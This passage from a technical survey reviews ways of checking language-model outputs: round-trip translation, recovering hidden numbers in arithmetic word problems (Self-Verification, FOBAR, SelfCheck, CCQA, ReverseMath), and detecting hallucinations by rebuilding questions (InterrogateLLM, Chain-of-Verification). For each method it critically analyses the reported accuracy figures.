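The comparison with human judgement used ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' replies. It covered six configurations (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without reasoning) and replaced the chains with simple round trips through seven widely spoken languages. User ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with round-trip pass rates, −0.09 with scores on MT-AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems translated into other languages, and −0.26 with scores on INCLUDE,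 which asks multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge.

With only six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two orderings differ by one swap of neighbours. Of the 720 possible orderings, 6 would match at least this closely, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008. But the six configurations come from only three model families, so they are not fully independent, and the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. LMArena users also vote on replies to all sorts of requests, not just translations. The result shows that round trips rank these models roughly as LMArena users do, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular translation was correct.

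Several findings strengthen the case against the existing benchmarks. Scores on MT-AIME24 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on an English mathematics test, and the correlation between INCLUDE and an English knowledge test was 0.83. Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. When Qwen3-235B failed a mathematics problem in French, Russian or Thai, it had always understood the question but reasoned badly. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of its errors in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in knowledge. Most of the models they examined reasoned in English whatever the language of the question.

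Round trips revealed two weaknesses that such tests don't show. The average pass rate for informal writing was 31%, compared with 62% for texts that tested plain logical content. Pass rates also collapsed in languages with little training data. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed, with the chains grouped by how much training data their languages have.

| Model | High | Medium | Low |
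|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 87.5 | 66.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.0 | 61.0 | 1.2 |

Because of the chains, these numbers are worse than what an ordinary user would experience. Each text goes through five translations, so a model that got each one right 90% of the time would pass only 59% of texts if its errors were independent. A failure on the South American chain also doesn't show whether Quechua or Guarani caused it.

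Skorobogat and colleagues' results don't really support their conclusion that reasoning often hurts translation. Of the seven models they ran with and without reasoning, five did better overall with it. On informal text, three did better with it, two of them by more than 12 points.

They also tried to answer the old objections by testing models on 60 extra sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar. The model rankings on these sentences had a 0.95 correlation with those on the main test, and they take this as a sign that the objections no longer apply. But both rankings come from round trips, so if clean reversals of bad translations inflated one score, they would inflate the other too. The intermediate texts provide more relevant evidence, since they show that the stronger models often carried an awkward phrase through the chain without repairing it.

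Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, used a simpler design, in which 53 models translated 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, one language at a time. While looking for difficult sentences, they found that a frontier model handled most of the classic traps almost perfectly, including idioms, which were the hardest category in the extra test by Skorobogat and colleagues. The longer chains in that test may explain the difference. The most consistent remaining errors concerned who did what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" would come back as "the concerns were dismissed", which omits the actor.

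### One translation or a model's ability

The good correlations above are all for averages over many sentences, and the results for single sentences are much weaker. Moon and colleagues measured how often their method agreed with people about which of two translations of the same sentence was better. Their figures for BERTScore work out to agreement in about 56% of comparisons for translation into English and 63% for translation out of it, where guessing would give 50%. Measures that used a human translation for comparison reached only 61% to 72%, so the task is hard for any automatic method. Zhuo and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 and 0.44 between round-trip scores and human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.47 and 0.64 for a model trained to estimate quality directly. Adding round trips to that model improved its correlations by only 0.01 to 0.02.

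A modern judging model might do better on single sentences, but the 2026 studies don't show whether it does. Burkert and colleagues had three professional linguists score 300 round trips, and the linguists' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average of the three judging models. But the linguists were comparing English with English, so their scores confirm that the models can judge whether two English sentences mean the same, and don't show whether the translation in between was good.

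Averaging removes the effect of luck, such as two errors that happen to cancel, but not faults that a round trip can never detect. Burkert and colleagues give the Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen", meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand". The last word has the wrong ending and should be "Thaimaahan". Any competent back-translation would still return the correct English, so the person sending the letter would never learn of the mistake. In a separate test, models that translated well were close to chance at spotting errors of this kind, although linguists had picked the sentences to be hard.

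Round-trip translation therefore measures how well a model carries meaning out of a language and back, averaged over many texts. The score covers both directions, so when one model does both, a low score doesn't show which one failed (later work on word problems tries to separate the steps). For a single letter, a mismatch is a good reason to ask a German speaker about that sentence, but a match is only mildly reassuring. We can't say how mildly, because these studies report correlations and average scores, which aren't enough to calculate $t$ and $f$. Calculating them would take a batch of translations that bilingual readers have marked as acceptable or not.

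## Arithmetic answers checked by recovering a hidden number or redoing a step

Arithmetic word problems have answer keys, unlike translations, so researchers can measure how often a check is right. Comparing a recovered number with the original is also simple, because the two either match or don't.

Suppose a shirt costs $60 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The correct answer is $75. To check it, we hide the 60 and ask what a $75 shirt costs after 20% off. The result is $60, so the answer passes. A common mistake is to add 20% of 60 and answer $72. But a $72 shirt costs $57.60 after 20% off, so this answer fails. The check works well here because it only requires applying the discount. The original question requires undoing it, which is harder and is where the mistake happened.

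Suppose the model reads "20%" as "$20" and answers $80. If it reads the discount correctly the second time, an $80 shirt comes to $64 and the answer fails. If it misreads the discount again, it gets 80 − 20 = 60 and the wrong answer passes. Hiding the discount instead of the sale price doesn't help, since 80 − 60 = 20 also matches the number in the question. The check misses this shared error because it hides only one number, and the model can misread the rest of the question in the same way as before.

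### Self-Verification

Weng and colleagues, whose apple problem appeared earlier, use this kind of check to choose between candidate answers. Their method, Self-Verification, has five steps:

1. The model answers the question five times with step-by-step reasoning, which gives up to five different candidates.
2. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question and answer as a statement, such as "The shirt cost $72 before the discount".
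3. A text-matching rule finds the numbers in the question and replaces each in turn with X.
4. The model solves for X ten times.
5. The candidate that recovers the hidden numbers most often wins.

If the question contains $R$ numbers $f_1, \dots, f_R$, and $\hat{f}_r^{(p)}(y)$ is the model's $p$-th attempt to recover $f_r$ from the candidate $y$, the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{f}_r^{(p)}(y) = f_r\right]$$

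where the bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The candidate with the highest score wins. Hiding every number in turn limits the damage from numbers that don't affect the answer. The model will usually fail to recover those whichever candidate it starts from, so they rarely change the ranking.

The results come from OpenAI models of 2022. On GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school word problems, Self-Verification raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 60.8% with a single answer to 65.1%. On five other arithmetic sets, the gains were between 1.1 and 3.6 points. An older model that solved only 14% of GSM8K improved by less than 0.1 points on it, presumably because it couldn't solve the backward problems either.

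A single answer is a weak baseline, however. With majority voting over many samples, code-davinci-002 scored 78.0% on GSM8K, and using Self-Verification to choose between the top two answers raised that only to 78.3%. Recovering numbers did provide some information about which answer was right. On the 601 GSM8K questions whose candidates included both the right answer and at least one wrong one, Self-Verification picked the right one 58.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the model's single most likely answer and 35.7% for a random pick.

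### FOBAR

Self-Verification scores each candidate without considering how many samples supported it. In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues include those votes in the score. They also drop the rewriting step, because the model sometimes garbles the statement. Their method, FOBAR, keeps the original question but replaces one number with x, then appends a fixed sentence that gives the candidate as the known answer and asks for x.

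If $M_F$ is the number of forward samples, a candidate's forward probability is its share of the votes:

$$P_F(y) = \frac{\text{samples that gave } y}{M_F}$$

Its backward probability is its share of all exact recoveries. With $Z_y$ as the number of recoveries from $y$, and $\epsilon$ as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$P_B(y) = \frac{Z_y + \epsilon}{\sum_{y'} (Z_{y'} + \epsilon)}$$

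FOBAR then picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$P(y) \propto P_F(y)^{\alpha} \, P_B(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary voting, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the backward check alone. Jiang and colleagues use 0.5 and report that the value makes little difference over a wide range.

In their example, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The correct answer is 21, but 24 of 40 samples gave 23, the middle number, and only 16 gave 21. All ten backward attempts from 21 recovered 69, while all ten from 23 computed 23 + 25 + 27 = 75. The combined scores are $\sqrt{0.4 \times 1} \approx 0.63$ for 21 and almost zero for 23, so FOBAR selects 21 despite the majority for 23. Because FOBAR multiplies the two probabilities, a candidate whose backward attempts never recover the hidden number scores below any candidate whose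 attempts recover it at least once, however many votes it has.

The table gives average accuracy over six arithmetic sets, all with the same basic step-by-step prompt. The models are old.

| Method | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6 | 82.7 | 90.6 |
| Self-Verification | 75.8 | 83.2 | 90.7 |
| Majority vote | 81.4 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Backward check alone | 82.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
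| FOBAR | 83.5 | 86.6 | 91.4 |

Self-Verification did worse than voting on all three models here, so the small gains over voting that Weng and colleagues saw don't seem reliable. FOBAR's lead over voting shrank from 2.1 points to 0.3 as the models improved. FOBAR also makes eight backward attempts for each combination of number and candidate answer, so a question with four numbers and three candidates needs 96 more generations.

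Choosing between candidates can't help when all of them are wrong. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and a prompt with more complex examples, voting failed on 505 questions, and for 211 of those none of the samples was correct. FOBAR fixed a net 54 of the other 294.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from right candidates as from wrong ones. In the notation used for the financial exam questions, a single successful recovery therefore has a $t/f$ of about 2, compared with 1.54 for consistent answers to rewritten questions. Each further successful recovery raises the ratio by less than a factor of 2, because the models tend to repeat a misreading.

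### Numbers that a correct answer cannot return

A school needs to take 37 pupils on a trip in vans that hold 8. Since 37 / 8 = 4.625, it needs 5 vans. To check this answer, the model hides the 37 and calculates how many pupils 5 vans of 8 can take. The natural result is 40, not 37, so the check rejects a correct answer. The original number can't be recovered after rounding up, because any number of pupils from 33 to 40 needs 5 vans.

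The problem is worse if one of the candidates is 4.625, because 4.625 × 8 is exactly 37, so the check ranks this unusable answer above the correct one. Squaring a number, taking the larger of two quantities or taking a remainder can cause the same problem, since several inputs give the same result.

One remedy is to ask the model whether 37 is consistent with the answer, instead of asking it to recover the number. Five vans hold 40, which is enough, and four hold 32, which isn't, so 5 passes, and 4.625 fails as long as the model accounts for the number of vans having to be whole. But the prompt now includes the 37, so the model may confirm it without checking.

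### SelfCheck

In *SelfCheck*, Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) criticise Self-Verification for assuming that a correct solution always lets the model recover every condition in the question. Their method has the model redo each step of the solution in turn, without seeing the original version of that step, rather than work backward.

In one SelfCheck example, a solution has reached the equation $6x = x^2 + y^2$ and needs the area of the circle it describes. The next step completes the square incorrectly and gets $(x - \tfrac{3}{2})^2 + y^2 = \tfrac{9}{4}$. SelfCheck first prompts the model for the step's goal, which the model gives as completing the square to put the equation into the standard form of a circle. A second call identifies the earlier facts the step depends on, in this case only the previous equation. A third call redoes the step from that goal and equation, and gets a circle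 with centre (3, 0) and radius 3. A fourth call compares the two versions and classifies the new one as supporting the original, contradicting it or not directly related to it. Here the new version contradicts the original, whose mistake would have made the area $9\pi/4$ instead of $9\pi$.

A solution with $n_c$ contradicted steps and $n_u$ unrelated ones gets the confidence score

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,n_c + 0.3\,n_u}}$$

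This gives 1 if every step has support, 0.85 after one unrelated result, 0.54 after one contradiction and 0.24 after two. Supported steps don't affect the score, because a long solution isn't more likely to be right than a short one. When there are several solutions, each counts as a vote for its answer with weight $w$.

Miao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, on MathQA, which has multiple-choice problems at middle-school level, and on part of MATH, which has competition problems. In one experiment the model wrote only two solutions per question. If exactly one of them is right, an ordinary vote is a coin toss, and the published figures show how often SelfCheck did better than that:

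| Solver and checker | GSM8K | MathQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 checks GPT-3.5 | 61% | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4 checks GPT-4 | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 checks GPT-4 | 62% | 76% | 55% |

Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 checked answers better than GPT-4 on the two easier sets because a different model makes different mistakes. That may be true, but each GPT-4 test used only 500 questions, and the gap was about six questions on GSM8K and one or two on MathQA. GPT-4 was the better checker on the hardest set, where there were more cases to judge.

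SelfCheck can also accept or reject a single solution. With GPT-3.5, keeping only the most trusted solutions raised the share that were correct from 67.5% to 76.5% on GSM8K, from 59.4% to 82.2% on MathQA and from 34.6% to 50.8% on MATH. These increases correspond to $t/f$ ratios of about 1.6, 3.2 and 2.0, but the strictest setting also rejects many correct solutions.

Most of SelfCheck's improvement over a plain question about the whole solution came from narrowing down what the model had to look at. Miao and colleagues tried several variants on 100 MathQA questions and averaged the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Asking about the whole solution at once scored 55.0%, and asking about each step in a single call scored 57.2%. Collecting the relevant facts first and then asking directly whether the step was correct scored 63.1%,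 or 64.2% with a worked example in the prompt. Full SelfCheck, which redoes the step, scored 66.7%. That is only 2.5 to 3.6 points higher, and with 100 questions, a difference that small could be chance.

SelfCheck can miss a wrongly chosen step because it takes the goal from the step it is checking. If a solution to the shirt problem adds 20% of 60 to 60, and the model describes the goal as "add 20% to the sale price", then a correct second attempt also gives 72. SelfCheck should therefore catch mistakes in carrying out a step more easily than mistakes in choosing it. Hiding a number does roughly the opposite, and the backward check rejected 72 because it did not depend on how the model had reached that answer.

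### CCQA

Another approach is to rebuild the entire question from the solution. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025), short for cycle consistency in question answering, is a method of this kind designed for small models, which often can't follow the long instructions that other self-checks require.

The small model first writes five solutions. If at least three agree, CCQA accepts the majority answer and does no further checking. Otherwise, a separate model reads each solution, without the question, and writes the question that it seems to answer. CCQA compares each rebuilt question with the original by word overlap (BLEU) and by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and picks the solution with the highest score:

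$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{BLEU} + 0.6 \times \text{cosine similarity}$$

This can catch the misreading that the hidden-number check missed. A solution that takes $20 off the shirt's price should lead the rebuilding model to write a question about a $20 discount, while the original has a 20% discount. The rebuilding model never saw the original, so it can't misread it. The score may not register the difference, though, since the two questions differ by a single symbol. The wrong answer of 72 should be easier to detect, because its working looks like the solution to a question about a price increase.

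A slip in the arithmetic may go unnoticed, though. In one of Kim and Yoon's examples, the solution gives the weight of Marco's father's strawberries as 11 pounds and the combined weight as 30, so Marco's weighed 19. If the solution had given 30 − 11 = 18, the rebuilt question would probably have been the same. The rebuilt question also opens with Marco and his father going strawberry picking, a detail that isn't in the solution. The rebuilding model evidently fills in likely details, which can make a question look more faithfully recovered than it was.

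Kim and Yoon tested eight models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on three arithmetic and three common-sense benchmarks. CCQA beat majority voting in 36 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, tied in 7 and lost in 5. Most of the gains were small. The largest arithmetic gain was on MultiArith, where Llama 3.2 3B rose from 93.9% to 98.9%, or nine more correct answers out of 180. On GSM8K, the same model rose only from 69.3% to 69.6%. Qwen2.5 3B did better on GSM8K with a single answer (33.0%) than with either voting (29.1%) or CCQA (30.7%).

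The rebuilding step ran only when there was no clear majority, which happened on 36% of GSM8K questions. On those, accuracy averaged 19.2% with voting and 22.1% with CCQA. Small models are very often wrong when their solutions differ, and in many of those cases all five solutions were probably wrong.

Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B often produced text that wasn't a question when asked to rebuild one, so Kim and Yoon used existing question-answer pairs to train Flan-T5, a model with about 250 million parameters, to generate questions from answers. They also tried several similarity measures and weights, and chose the combination that did best across their benchmarks. If they used the test questions to choose it, the reported gains are slightly too high. CCQA still outperformed voting when they raised the number of solutions to ten.

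CCQA also worked on common-sense questions, which may not contain a number to hide. The next section covers rebuilding questions from factual answers.

### Whether working backward is harder

The shirt check was easier than the shirt question, but that is unusual. Most school problems give the starting quantities and ask for the result, so hiding a starting quantity turns a multiplication into a division or a simple sum into an equation. If the model can't solve the backward problem, even a right answer will fail the check.

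Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023), in *Fill in the Blank*, measured this obstacle in the models of the time. They blanked out one number in each problem, supplied the correct answer and asked for the missing number. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of GSM8K problems in the normal direction and 38.6% in reverse. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 58.4% to 10.8%. Even on MultiArith, where it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, GPT-4 recovered only 54.8% of the missing numbers. Because the models always received the correct answer, the reverse scores estimate $t$ for one backward attempt. A pass-or-fail check with GPT-4 would have rejected about six in ten correct answers on GSM8K.

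That explains why the early methods ranked candidates instead of judging each one right or wrong. Ranking still works when the model rarely recovers the hidden number, as long as it does so even less often from wrong answers.

Much of the difficulty came from the wording. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the reversed GSM8K problems rose from 10.8% to 36.1% when it first rewrote each problem to state the known answer as a fact and call the missing number x. Accuracy reached 48.7% when it also wrote the problem as equations and had a program solve them. This is evidence against FOBAR's fixed template, which keeps the original question and adds another one after it. The template avoids rewriting mistakes but makes the problem more confusing for the model.

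Deb and colleagues also checked each recovered number by putting it back into the problem and solving forward. Combining three methods with this check raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on reversed GSM8K problems to 65.3%, above its 58.4% on the originals. Checking was easier than solving because the model was better at solving forward than backward. Self-Verification and FOBAR, at least on ordinary problems, solve forward and check backward, which makes the check the harder step.

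Models trained on mathematics had the same weakness. *MetaMath* (2023) gives the example of a man who pays $110 for five 4-pound packs of beef. When a model was given the $110 and asked for the number of packs, it answered 27, which is close to 110 divided by 4, as if the beef cost a dollar a pound.

### Reversed problems in 2026

Newer models have closed most of the gap on easy problems. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, reversed problems from six sets and gave the original and reversed versions to 20 open models, with ten attempts at each problem. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each reversed problem in natural language, then tried to solve it. If it found more than one answer or didn't get the hidden number, Zhao and colleagues tried again or discarded the problem, so they would not have kept the van problem as it was.

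The table gives the percentage of correct attempts on the original problems and then on the reversed ones. AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6 → 96.5 | 56.8 → 37.5 | 41.8 → 28.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | 93.2 → 89.0 | 32.5 → 21.1 | 20.0 → 13.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 → 84.7 | 40.0 → 31.8 | 32.1 → 22.9 |
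| Llama3.1-8B | 52.1 → 41.4 | 1.4 → 1.1 | 0.4 → 11.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 95.0 → 96.1 | 25.0 → 26.8 | 16.4 → 43.6 |

On GSM8K, the better models now recover the hidden number about as often as they solve the original problem, so false alarms should be much less common than in 2023. But on competition problems from AIME 2024, all nine DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron and Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering, did 5 to 19 points worse on the reversed versions than on the originals. With a $t$ of 0.375, even DeepSeek-R1-32B would reject most correct answers if it made only one backward attempt. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop in all nine models probably isn't due to chance.

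Some weaker models did much better on the reversed AIME 2025 problems than on the originals. Gemma3-27B, for example, solved 16.4% of the originals and 43.6% of the reversed versions. Zhao and colleagues attribute such jumps partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. Another possible reason is that the hidden number in a competition problem is often a small whole number, which is easier to guess than an answer that can be anything up to 999. If so, a model could also recover it from a wrong answer, which would raise the false agreement rate. ReverseMath can't test this because it always supplies the correct answer and so measures only $t$.

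Zhao and colleagues also found signs of memorised answers. On reversed GSM8K problems, 1.4% of replies gave the answer to the original problem instead of the hidden number. With a plain template much like FOBAR's, 5.7% did. In one case a model correctly computed −1, then rejected it because a length can't be negative and produced a made-up calculation ending in 20, the original answer. In a check, such a reply counts against a correct answer. Models from the same family also tended to fail on the same reversed problems, so a checker from another family might avoid some of these false alarms.

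Training on reversed problems helps a little. Zhao and colleagues trained four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems plus their reversed versions, and compared them with the same models trained on each original problem twice. The reversed problems gave better results in 17 of 24 comparisons. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) trains models to choose whether to work forward or backward. Its 14-billion-parameter model worked backward on 12% of GSM8K problems and on 79% of a set of mostly backward problems.

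### Testing the answer against the conditions

Recent work on hard problems mostly no longer asks the model to recover a hidden number. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model plan how to test an answer against the conditions in the question, for instance by substituting it into an equation or checking that it lies in the allowed range. Software does the exact algebra. This check would accept the answer of 5 vans. However, nothing is hidden and the judging model also sees the full solution, so the method lacks the protection of a blind second generation.

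An answer can also meet every condition and still be wrong. If a question asks for the largest whole number whose square is below 50, 6 satisfies the inequality, but the answer is 7. BiVerify therefore adds a forward check, which goes through the solution's main claims in order and tests whether the solution has found all the cases or the true maximum. If a check fails, the model revises either the solution or the plan for checking it, and a revised solution has to pass both checks again.

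Zou and colleagues tested seven configurations of DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 170 competition problems. Three of the configurations used extended reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 54.4% with the backward check alone, 61.4% with the forward check alone and 65.7% with both. Using both checks corrected 40.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.1% of the right ones wrong.

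These gains reflect a good deal of extra work as well as checking. GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning rose from 22.9% to 70.6%, and the forward check alone produced the whole increase. The model had first answered quickly and then got several more rounds with algebra software, so it may have been solving the problems properly for the first time. DeepSeek V4 Flash with extended reasoning started and finished at 88.8%. The backward check alone raised it to 89.4%, one more problem out of 170, and the forward check alone lowered it to 86.5%.

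## Factual answers and unsafe requests checked by rebuilding the question

Most factual answers contain no number to hide, so a check has to rebuild the whole question, as Kim and Yoon did for word problems. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) use this method in *InterrogateLLM* to look for hallucinations, or false statements that sound plausible.

### How InterrogateLLM works

The prompt contains a few example questions with their answers, followed by the new question. The check then has five steps:

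1. The model answers the new question.
2. A program reverses each example pair, so that the answer comes before its question, and adds the new answer at the end. A model that continues this pattern will write a question for the new answer.
3. The model does this five times. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, rises from 0.6 to 0.92 so that the later attempts vary more.
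4. The program averages the embedding similarity between the original question $x$ and each of the rebuilt questions $x'_1, \dots, x'_5$.
5. If the average is below 0.91, the program flags the answer as a hallucination.

With $e$ as the embedding and $K = 5$, the score is

$$\text{sim} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(e(x),\, e(x'_k)\big)$$

Yehuda and colleagues chose the cut-off using pairs of Quora questions, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings, so the method needs no answer key.

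They tested GPT-3 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They asked the models to list the casts of 3,000 films, give the author and publication year of 3,000 books, and name the capitals of 181 countries. A cast list counted as a hallucination if its overlap with the reference list (names on both lists divided by names on either) was below 80%, so missing names lowered the score as well as invented ones. The example answer for *Jumanji* names 26 people, so a reply with only ten of those names and no false ones would score 38% and count as a hallucination. This may explain some of the very high error rates for films.

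The table gives the share of wrong answers, then the balanced accuracy of the check in per cent, which is the average of $t$ and $1 - f$. The accuracy columns differ in which model rebuilds the question, except the last, which is for SelfCheckGPT. In this resampling method, the model answers the same question several more times and GPT-3 judges whether the new answers support the first one.

| Answers from | Wrong | Same model | GPT-3 | All three | SelfCheckGPT |
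|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 37% | 73.9 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, films | 87% | 75.0 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 72% | 74.6 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3, books | 38% | 67.3 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, books | 66% | 70.7 | 78.7 | 76.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, books | 58% | 70.9 | 75.4 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

When GPT-3 rebuilt the questions, InterrogateLLM beat SelfCheckGPT in every comparison, by 4 to 15 points. Yehuda and colleagues noticed that SelfCheckGPT's extra samples often repeated the original mistake. Tan and colleagues later measured this kind of repeated error. In this case, working backward from the answer to the question did expose some of these errors.

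Balanced accuracy puts a lower bound on $t/f$, though it doesn't give $t$ and $f$ separately. If $B$ is the balanced accuracy, then $t - f = 2B - 1$, and since $t$ cannot exceed 1, $t/f$ is at least $1/(2 - 2B)$. For Llama 2 7B's film answers, the best balanced accuracy was 81.3%, so the ratio is at least 2.7. Since 87% of those answers were wrong, a pass raises the chance that an answer is correct from 13% to at least 29%. The real chance may be much higher, but the published results don't rule out the possibility that most of the answers that passed were wrong.

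Using three models together helped less than Yehuda and colleagues suggest. It raised balanced accuracy above the best single model's only for Llama 2's film answers, and lowered it for GPT-3's film answers and for all the books. The fixed cut-off of 0.91 may be the cause, since weaker models probably write worse questions even from correct answers, which pulls the average below it. The three models together were best or nearly best for both films and books on AUC, which needs no cut-off because it measures the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Scoring each answer by its closest rebuilt question instead of the average also supports this explanation. It lowered AUC, from 0.813 to 0.782 for films, but raised balanced accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

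Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, ran InterrogateLLM on eight newer open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-35B, with tasks from trivia to programming. Its AUC averaged 0.71 to 0.74 per model, the best result among methods that need no training, but it beat the next best, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, by at most 0.022. Asking the model to state its confidence scored only 0.52 to 0.55. A detector that Deng and colleagues trained on the internal activations of other models outscored all of these, with 0.79 to 0.83 on the Llama and Qwen models. Model size made little difference to InterrogateLLM, which scored 0.71 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.74 on the 70-billion one.

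### Answers that fit many questions

If a model correctly answers "Paris" to the question "In which city did Chopin die?", the answer contains nothing about Chopin. A model that has to rebuild the question from it will probably write "What is the capital of France?", and the check will produce a false alarm. Yehuda and colleagues list such answers as a limitation, but their tests mostly avoid the problem. After several example pairs about capitals, a model given "The capital is Paris" only has to fill in the country. When the answer is a long cast list, it usually fits only one film.

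A model could rebuild the question from a fuller answer, such as "Chopin died in Paris", but it could do so equally well from the false answer "Chopin died in Vienna". This is leakage, since the model rebuilds the question from words the answer copied from it. The answer therefore has to identify the question through its facts rather than its wording, and a single common fact rarely does. The same problem arises when question rebuilding is used to filter training data, as in work covered later.

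A wrong answer can also lead back to the right question. If a model answers "The capital is Sydney" when asked about Australia, the question rebuilt from that answer will probably still be "What is the capital of Australia?". Yehuda and colleagues saw shared errors of this kind and report that using several models reduced them. Partly false answers are also hard to catch, because a cast list with one invented actor still identifies the film.

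Balanced accuracy on the capital-city questions was still between 95% and 100%. GPT-3 made no mistakes, while Llama 2 7B got 25% wrong and the larger Llama 2 got 60% wrong. A model that really confused so many cities should have made some errors like naming Sydney as Australia's capital, so many of the wrong replies may have been malformed and easy to spot.

One way to avoid the false alarm over Paris is to accept any question that fits the answer. The model writes such a question and answers it without seeing the first answer, and the check compares the two answers. Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, ran this loop on 16 models, starting from 3,443 correct answers to trivia and arithmetic questions. When the answer was a name or other text, the models wrote valid questions slightly more often than they answered questions correctly. When it was a number, they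 wrote valid questions much less often than they answered correctly, with a gap of more than 80 percentage points for some Llama 3 and Command R models. Given the number 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered its own question with 77.

Balepur and colleagues separated failures of the question from failures of the answer. In the failures involving numbers, the question was usually invalid. The model then either answered the invalid question wrongly or answered it correctly, as GPT-4 did with prime numbers. Claude Opus correctly answered an invalid question in 33% of cases. Every starting answer was correct, so all these mismatches are false alarms.

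Like other output-side comparisons, this loop can pass a wrong answer. If a model wrongly says that London hosted the 1900 Olympics, it can rebuild the question as "What is the capital of the United Kingdom?", answer "London" again and pass. Comparing answers accepts too many errors when the answers are short. Comparing the original question with the rebuilt one is too strict for short answers and rejects too many correct ones.

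### Asking about each fact again

Another approach is to ask about the answer's individual claims. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) have a model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft's claims, answer those questions, and revise the draft. In their example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where each was born, the model answers Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, and the revised list leaves both out.

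This avoids the Paris problem because the checking question names the person, so the model only has to supply the birthplace. The checking question can also be much easier than the original task. In one test on lists of people by profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested how much it matters that the model can't see the draft while it answers. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in a single prompt, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions together in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. All three versions used Llama 65B, a 2023 model. For the test on lists of people, we can estimate $t$ and $f$ from the average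 numbers of right and wrong names before and after revision. These estimates are approximate because a revised list can contain new names.

| Version | Correct names in the list | $t$ | $f$ | $t/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, no check | 17% | – | – | – |
| Joint | 29% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.64 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| Factored | 32% | 0.64 | 0.27 | 2.4 |

Hiding the draft mainly helps to remove wrong names, but it also removes some right ones. More than a third of the correct names disappeared, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues understate when they call it relatively small. On harder list questions, such as "Name some endemic orchids of Vietnam", the share of correct entries was 12% in the drafts, 15% with the joint version and 22% with the factored one.

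For biographies, an automatic fact-checker supported 55.9% of the facts in the drafts, 60.8% with the joint version and 63.7% with the factored one. Adding a separate prompt that compared each new answer with the draft raised the share to 71.4%. The comparison therefore added 7.7 points, more than the 2.9 gained by hiding the draft. The biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3, but nearly all the lost facts were wrong. Multiplying the figures gives about 9.3 correct facts before and 8.8 after.

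The wording of the checking question also affects accuracy. In the factored version, 22% of entries on the harder lists were correct with open questions, compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. The model tends to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it is true. Such a question also repeats part of the draft in a prompt that was supposed to exclude it.

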